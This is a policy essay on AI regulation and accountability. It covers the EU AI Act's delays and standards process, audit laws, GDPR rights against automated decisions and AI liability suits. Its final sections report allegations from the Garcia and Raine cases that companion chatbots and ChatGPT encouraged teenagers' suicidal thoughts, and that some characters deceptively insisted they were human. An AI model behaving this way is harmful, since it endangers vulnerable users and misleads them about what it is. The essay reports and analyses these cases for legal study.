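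The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, which postpones the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national frameworks for conformity assessment, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

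Some delay was hard to avoid. If vendors had needed to certify their tools in August 2026 without standards, careful ones might have held products back while others signed a declaration without knowing whether their tools complied. But the delay disadvantages the people these systems assess, who have to rely on other laws in the meantime.

That problem may also last well beyond December 2027. A hiring tool already on the market by then need not comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and COBALT points out that the regulation does not explain how large a change has to be. Vendors update software constantly, so whether a tool stays exempt can depend on how "significantly" is interpreted. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a vendor with only private customers has a reason to launch early and describe every later update as minor.

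### New York City's published ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. The city prescribes how to calculate bias, which the AI Act does not. For each group, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate.

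Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer may publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool, though the ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who sued for discrimination.

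A published ratio is easy to check and compare, but also easy to misread. If a tool selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. A tool that selected people at random would score about 1.00 over many applicants but would be useless for hiring. A regulator setting a pass mark would also need at least a minimum sample size and some measure of accuracy.

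Enforcement has been weak. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing report means that an employer broke the law, uses a tool outside its scope or uses no tool at all.

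The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people support the argument that rejected applicants rarely know enough to object. They also show that a testing duty achieves little when nobody looks for employers who ignore it. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider that decides its tool falls within an exception to the high-risk rules to document that decision and register the tool anyway. This gives inspectors a list to start from, though the EU still needs inspectors to use it.

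### Can engineers set standards for rights?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the Act would leave value judgments to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. If a standard accepted a ratio of 0.75 for the hiring tool, for example, a technical committee would in effect have decided how much inequality between men and women is tolerable in recruitment. Voters could not remove that committee, and most would never have heard of it.

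The way JTC 21 has worked gives the objection some force. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the late AI standards by skipping the formal vote, normally the last step, for any draft that received a positive result in the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure, which also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, could undermine consensus.

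Smith counts 17 outside partner and liaison organisations that could comment on the draft of EN 18286, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer body ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. But the right to comment is worth less if the committee can publish the standard before dealing with the comments. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, had also questioned JTC 21's transparency rules and its mix of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

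Supporters of standards can reply that nobody can check compliance with a vague duty. An inspector who has to decide whether 500 hiring tools use "sufficiently representative" data will end up arguing with 500 vendors. If a standard specifies which groups to compare, how many applicants to test and how to report the uncertainty, the inspector can check each vendor's file for what is missing. Vagueness also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers to defend whatever they did. And meeting a standard creates only a presumption of conformity, and a court can still rule that a tool with a CE mark discriminated unlawfully.

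This reply is convincing about how to measure, but much less so about what result is acceptable, because knowing how to calculate a ratio of 0.70 gives an engineer no special authority to approve it. Elected legislators could set the acceptable ratio themselves, or at least require the standards bodies to justify theirs in public. Article 41 of the AI Act provides a partial safeguard by letting the Commission adopt its own common specifications when harmonised standards insufficiently address fundamental rights. That would move the decision to officials who answer, though rather distantly, to the European Parliament.

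### Risk tiers for frontier models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Frontier models themselves do not go through conformity assessment, so a large language model gets no CE mark and no notified body examines it before release.

A product built on a frontier model may still need certification. A company that turns a general chatbot into a CV ranker becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to complete the whole procedure. If the model's own developer sold the ranker, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise it. Either way, the assessment would cover the tool's use in recruitment, but not whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

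The nearest equivalent for the models themselves is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. A company that signs it writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The company must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, the company defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a company might define a lower cyber tier as helping a novice carry out known attacks, and a higher one as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. It would also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the company can use other criteria.

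The company then uses capability evaluations and other evidence to place the model in a tier, and decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work worse than expected. Development or release can go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

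The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for these decisions within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Separating these roles should make it harder for the manager who wants to launch a model to be the only judge of its safety.

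A tier works like a pass mark that the company sets for itself. The hiring vendor also decides what accuracy level is appropriate, but here the possible harm is far greater. The code does require the company to commit to a tier in advance, so lowering its standards just before a launch means changing a document that the AI Office has seen. The Office can also reject the company's reasoning and use its formal powers. But two developers can set their tiers at different levels, so one company might accept a model that its rival considers too dangerous to release.

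### Independent auditors

If companies write their own limits, outsiders can at least check whether the companies respect them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that leading AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They propose private auditors with secure access to models, training records and staff, who would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They do not think publishing more information would solve the problem, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

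The audits would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second level gives auditors more access to confidential information and a wider view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

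Even a good audit can become outdated within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A CE mark has no comparable expiry date, although substantial changes require a new assessment. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits. But the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms doing poor work.

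Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

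California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and the state expressly declines to endorse any model. A court may consider an audit that follows the identified standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

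From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

SB 813 and AB 1405 both try to protect auditors' independence, though less strictly than Brundage and colleagues would like. SB 813 allows the audited company to pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract, so Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies.

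Industry is divided on the California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a separate Californian regime would further fragment AI rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on capabilities.

The American audits, like the European code, mostly check a company's procedures. An Illinois auditor who finds that a developer has fully followed a weak safety framework may have to report substantial compliance. For full certification, a state would have to specify which capabilities require which safeguards, and give someone the power to refuse a model's release. The supply of competent auditors is also a constraint, and Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Illinois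 will need auditors a year before California's register has to open.

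## The case for individual rights under the GDPR

A recruitment tool can pass every test in its vendor's documentation and still treat one applicant unlawfully. It might rank someone last because an old database wrongly records that they were dismissed for theft. The error would hardly change the tool's accuracy rate, and an auditor would probably miss it. Under the GDPR, the applicant can demand to see the record, have it corrected and challenge a decision based on it if software made that decision alone.

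These rights have applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, whether or not a legislator has classed the software they use as high-risk. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In lending, this is usually a bank or credit agency rather than the firm that wrote the software.

### Owed to each person

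Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the campaign group Access Now argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that rights are "non-negotiable" and that companies must respect them whatever the level of risk. Under a risk-based law, it argued, a company weighs its own business against other people's rights and has an interest in concluding that the risk is small. The EU's data protection authorities, the national regulators that handle GDPR complaints, had taken a similar position during the GDPR negotiations.

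Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with software, and wrongful refusals fall from 3% to 1% of 500,000 applications a year. That is 10,000 fewer mistakes, and a regulator comparing risks and benefits would probably welcome the change. But the software still wrongly refuses 5,000 people, including some whom a loan officer would have accepted. On the rights view, the benefit to the 10,000 does not override the rights of the 5,000, each of whom can still ask what data the bank used and have a person review the application. Honouring these rights burdens the bank much less than a ban would, because it can keep its software.

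The GDPR states that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, and the Court of Justice of the European Union repeats this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). "Non-negotiable" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Access Now has a stronger argument about who should do the balancing. When a dispute reaches an authority or a court, someone independent of the company weighs the interests and looks at the claimant's own case.

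General wording also lets courts deal with harms that no legislator listed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* compares GDPR cases with the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Many uses on the proposed high-risk list had already led to litigation. The list did not cover content moderation, tax-fraud detection or a Hungarian bank's software for detecting callers' emotions, all of which authorities and courts had also examined. Legislators added emotion recognition only after the Hungarian authority had acted against the bank.

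### The dispute over risk

Leufer and Hidvegi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that moving away from the GDPR's approach made the AI Act less able to protect human rights. One of Access Now's early worries was that dangerous systems would escape oversight by being wrongly classed as low-risk. The final Act leaves room for this in Article 6(3), which lets providers decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Tech Policy Press' *Digital rights are on the chopping block in the European Commission's omnibus* criticises this provision.

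Ebers (2024) takes the opposite view in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that if rules become stricter as risk rises, regulators can concentrate their limited staff on the worst dangers and spare harmless products. Ebers thinks the AI Act isn't risk-based enough because it ignores the benefits of AI, rests on little evidence about actual harm, and relies on a fixed list of software categories instead of case-by-case assessment.

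Ebers gives the example of a medical device that is more accurate than its rivals but whose workings nobody can explain. EU medical device law lets the manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. Many patients would presumably want the more accurate device, and a law based only on risks might deny it to them.

But Ebers, whose paper had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, also concedes that risk analysis is poorly suited to fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or does not, and adding up harm across society can hide severe harm to one person. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, sees less conflict and argues that fundamental rights already work as legal thresholds within the Act's risk-based scheme.

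For decisions about individuals, Ebers's concession seems close to decisive. Risk analysis can help an authority choose which banks to inspect first but can't determine whether a particular refusal was lawful. The risk-based side has the better argument about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because no identifiable person has suffered a violation before an attack, and a right to an explanation would be of little use afterwards.

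### From a request to a courtroom

| GDPR article | What a person can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Get a copy of their data and meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Other people's rights, including trade secrets |
| 22 | Not be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means | Exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent |
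| 77 | Complain to a data protection authority | Depends on the authority's resources and diligence |
| 78 | Take the authority to court over a binding decision or its failure to act | Adds another stage, often a slow one |
| 79 | Take the controller to court | Cost, and the risk of losing |
| 80 | Ask a non-profit body to act for them | Someone has to fund the body |
| 82 | Claim compensation | Proof of damage and its cause |

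A person refused a loan by a bank's software would normally start with an access request under Article 15. The request is free, and the bank has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. If the answer shows that the software alone made the decision, Article 22 may apply. It has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

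A bank that meets all three conditions can still rely on an exception, such as needing automated decisions to enter into loan contracts. It must then at least let the applicant give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

The applicant can complain to the authority for free. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) counts the GDPR among the most important protections against the abuse of personal data but says enforcement "has been lacking". An applicant who distrusts the authority can usually go straight to court, though a country may require a complaint first. De Gregorio and Demková's *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* (2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice accepted such a rule from Slovakia in the *Puškár* case because it relieved pressure on the courts.

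Litigation under the GDPR is less daunting than an ordinary negligence claim because the controller must be able to show that it followed the law's principles. A bank with no record of how it reached a decision is therefore in a weak position.

### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed an apparent loophole in Article 22. Before the ruling, a credit agency could say that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks, and a bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision.

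A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

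The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost every case when the score was poor, so the score significantly affected the applicant. A narrower reading would also have left her without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court of Justice added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

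The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, though it had already expressed serious doubts. Just establishing which rules applied took more than five years, from OQ's complaint in October 2018 to the Court of Justice's ruling in December 2023. But the ruling binds courts throughout the EU and applies to any company whose score largely determines what another company does. A vendor that ranks job applicants for employers could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

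### An explanation that a customer can use

The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* established what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic, and in October 2019 a court confirmed that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good, contrary to the assessment.

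CK then tried to have the ruling enforced, and the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had done enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court disagreed, saying CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required, and what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

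The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and what result it reached. The company has to explain, concisely and in plain language, which data it used and how. A formula alone or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy that right, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract.

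This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to contest a refusal or do better next time. It is less useful for finding discrimination, because an explanation of one score reveals little about how the system treats women or immigrants in general. It is also hard to know whether a simple explanation of a complex model is true. The Court insisted that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, but it did not say how accurate a simplified explanation must be.

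*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the Court's ruling on trade secrets. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The ruling should matter beyond credit scoring, because companies commonly cite trade secrecy as a reason for not explaining their software.

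### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing drivers used the same rights against software that managed their work. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments against Uber and Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, brought the appeals in support of the drivers. One case concerned four drivers whom Uber had dismissed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. Six other drivers sought data from Uber, and three from Ola.

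WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the dismissal case says Uber deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. The central question was whether software alone had made the decisions. Uber said its staff had reviewed them. The court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. It held that several processes met the test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability of fraud.

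Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding relevant explanations. Even after winning, the drivers did not get their information immediately. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied in a case involving two dismissed drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. That is far more than ordinary GDPR compensation. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to comply even when the original injury was small.

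Other authorities have been similarly sceptical of nominal human review. A Portuguese university used software to monitor students during exams and left the final decisions to its staff. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from the case that such decisions may still count as solely automated unless staff have instructions or training on when to follow the software's recommendations. It also reports that the Italian authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not verifying the accuracy of automated decisions about their riders. The GDPR's article on automated decisions doesn't explicitly require such checks, so the authority in effect derived a testing duty from a law about rights.

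### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped an entire Dutch government system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil-liberties groups had sued the Dutch state, and a trade union had joined them. The court had to decide whether the legislation behind SyRI respected the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law.

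The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the legislation did not balance it fairly against people's private lives. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not check them and people could hardly defend themselves. The court also saw a danger of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. It used GDPR principles to interpret Article 8 but did not decide whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. It declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

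The SyRI judgment is probably the best example of a court responding to a harm that no AI law had listed, since the EU did not yet have one. The claimants did not have to show that the system had wrongly accused a particular person, and the judgment protected people who had never heard of SyRI. But the court ruled about six years after the Netherlands authorised the system, and the ruling did not end the wider problem. Amnesty International says fraud-detection algorithms have disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, migrants and people on low incomes in several European countries, including the Netherlands.

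### What is lost control worth?

Most people who suffer a GDPR violation lose no money. Article 82 therefore also covers non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control over one's data. The Court of Justice set out the main conditions for such claims in a case about Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. One man learned that it had linked him to a party and claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The postal service had not shared the estimate with anyone.

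According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a press release on the case, a claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. The damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, partly because different courts would set that level differently. National law governs the amount of compensation, which must cover the damage in full.

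Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, soon had to apply those rules to a much larger incident. Unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import function, matched them to accounts and copied the public profile data. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users in 106 countries appeared online, according to Compliance's *BGH senkt Hürden für Schadensersatz bei Datenleck* (2024). A court in Bonn awarded one user €250. The appeal court in Cologne then dismissed the whole claim, and the Federal Court partly overturned that dismissal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Federal Court of Justice decision in lawsuit concerning scraping complex*.

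The Bundesgerichtshof held in *VI ZR 10/24* (2024) that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage. The claimant does not have to show misuse of the data or any other noticeable consequence. This comes close to compensating people for the infringement itself, but the claimant still has to show that the infringement caused the loss of control. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that about €100 in compensation would be acceptable, according to the law firm Loschelder (2024). When a later case put the loss-of-control question to the EU's Court of Justice again, OLG Nürnberg treated the question as settled in its *Endurteil v. 27.06.2025* (2025) and declined to wait for an answer.

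For one person, €100 is rarely worth a lawsuit. If a lawyer spent ten hours on the case at €200 an hour, the bill would be 20 times the award. Claimants who win can recover some costs, but those who lose may have to pay the other side's. Freshfields' *Warum Scraping-Klagen gegen Meta ein schlechtes Geschäft für Facebook-Nutzer und ihre Versicherer* (2024) reports more than 6,000 judgments that dismissed such claims entirely, a success rate of over 85% for Facebook's owner, Meta. The firm was representing Meta and published these figures before the Federal Court's ruling. With a 15% chance of success, a €100 claim has an expected value of €15 before costs.

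The ruling improved those odds. Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the user also partly succeeded on other requests, including one for a declaration that Meta must compensate for future damage. The declaration could be worth far more than €100 if a criminal used the phone number for fraud.

For a million people, the same award comes to €100 million if everyone claims. If only 2% do, the company pays €2 million, or €2 for each person affected. Taylor Wessing (2025) calculates that all six million affected German users could claim €600 million. Even that would be roughly a day and a half of Meta's revenue, which was about $165 billion in 2024. In Shavell's terms, the probability of being sued matters more to the company than the size of each award. Regulators' fines can be much larger, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious infringements.

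### Suing together

Collective redress is supposed to close the gap between €100 and €100 million. Under Article 80, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain, sue and, where national law allows it, claim compensation on their behalf. Member states may also let such bodies complain or sue without authorisation. This can help stop an unlawful practice, but under a recital of the GDPR a body may not be allowed to claim compensation without that authorisation.

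The Representative Actions Directive, an EU law on collective consumer claims, lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation for breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. National legislators choose whether consumers have to join a claim or are included unless they leave it. This choice can matter more than the amount awarded to each person. If a million people are each eligible for €100, a claim that 3% of them join is worth €3 million, while a claim that includes everyone except the 3% who leave is worth €97 million. A recital in the GDPR makes it uncertain whether data protection claims can include people automatically.

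Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, report that representative actions are expensive and that organisations struggle to fund them. The directive leaves each country to decide how to reduce the cost. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier also criticise relying on individuals to sue over discrimination, because one person's victory may leave the underlying practice in place. Discrimination law does help claimants by requiring the defendant to prove that it did not discriminate once the claimant has established a preliminary case. But a claimant who can't see how the software works may struggle to establish one.

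### The AI Act's complaint and explanation

The AI Act gives people affected by AI systems only two new rights, to complain under Article 85 and to receive an explanation under Article 86. People can complain under the Act even if the breach did not affect them, whereas under the GDPR only the person whose data is at issue can complain. But Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the market surveillance authority does not have to investigate or even reply, and that the Act does not provide for courts to review how it handles the complaint. Under the GDPR, by contrast, OQ could take the Hesse authority to court, which led to the SCHUFA ruling.

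AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes limits on that right beyond its restriction to high-risk systems. The right covers only certain fields, such as employment, education, essential services and policing, and only decisions that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so after the two credit-scoring judgments the GDPR will often apply instead. If a provider decides that its software falls within an exception to the high-risk rules, people lose the AI Act right unless an authority or court corrects the classification.

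Article 86 is most useful where a human makes the final decision. Suppose software flags a benefit claim as suspicious and a caseworker investigates before stopping the payments. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, because the caseworker made the decision. Under Article 86, the benefits office would still have to explain what part the software played and the main elements of the decision, and the claimant could ask for this without going to court. The right can also cover decisions based on data that isn't personal, such as shift allocations made by software using only anonymised figures. In each case the organisation that used the system must give the explanation, and the developer of any underlying general-purpose model has no duty to do so under Article 86.

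## The case for liability suits over AI harm

The rights to an explanation and to human review mostly bind the organisation that uses a system to judge someone. In a suit for damages, a claimant can sue the company that built the model, even if the model never crossed a threshold or appeared on a legislator's list. The claimant needs an injury that the law compensates and enough evidence to connect that injury to the company.

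The best argument for liability suits comes from Shavell's test of who knows more about the risk. A regulator's tests cover dangers that somebody has thought to measure. The developer sees users' complaints, its engineers' warnings and the model's everyday behaviour, so it may find a danger that no test covers. Suppose its engineers notice that a chatbot responds well to talk of self-harm in short conversations but badly in very long ones. No law sets a limit for this. But if the company expects the flaw to cost it $30 million in damages and a repair to cost $2 million, it will make the repair even if no official learns of the flaw.

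The law professor Gabriel Weil takes this argument furthest in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A developer collects the profits from a powerful model while strangers bear much of the risk, and liability addresses this directly by making the developer pay for the harm. Weil is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who regard tort law as important but secondary, mostly a "gap-filler" until governments have proper regulation.

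### What a claimant must prove

Most suits over AI injuries claim both negligence and product liability. Product liability can be strict if the manufacturer's product was defective, according to the legal technology company Darrow.

| Step | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of responsibility | The company owed the claimant a duty of care | The company supplied a product |
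| What went wrong | The company breached that duty by taking too little care | The product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning |
| Cause | The breach caused the injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Damage | The claimant suffered harm that the law compensates | The same |

Under strict liability, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it tested its model as thoroughly as its rivals did. But in practice strict liability can be close to negligence, because many American courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is much like asking whether the company was careful.

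### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had a licence for the company's technology. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) it let most of the disputed claims go ahead. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim.

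The defendants first argued that the app was a service rather than a product. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and over Dungeons & Dragons. The court in this case treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

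The same distinction would matter a great deal in a case about a frontier model. If the model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer would argue that information caused the harm, and the victims would argue that the model lacked a safeguard a competent designer would have included.

Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control. The court held that releasing the app to the public could meet that test, and pointed to the many allegations that the defendants knew the risks. According to the complaint, Google cited its safety and fairness policies when it refused to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021, while the founders still worked there.

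A company's private knowledge of a danger can become the claimant's best evidence. This gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers, because an investigation produces records that can be used against them in court. The law partly corrects for this by judging a company on what it should have known, and strict liability corrects for it further.

Garcia also claimed that the defendants had failed to warn her, and said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The court let this claim proceed without requiring her to show that she usually heeded warnings. It also allowed a deceptive trade practices claim based partly on characters that insisted they were real people.

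The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech blocked all the claims. The court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, at least so early in the case. This may be the part of the ruling most likely to be overturned. If a higher court held that such output is speech, it could stop many similar suits before they reached a jury.

The parties agreed to settle before any jury could decide whether the app caused the death. In January 2026 the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement covered several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

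A settlement spares a family a trial but gives other developers little guidance about what safe design requires. The only law left from *Garcia* is one trial court's view of which arguments a claimant may make. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that interim victories like the one in *Garcia* may give claimants false hope, or that a flood of such suits may destroy the AI industry. The second outcome seems unlikely while the leading cases end in private settlements or await a decision.

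### Proving cause in the ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's defence focuses on whether ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it.

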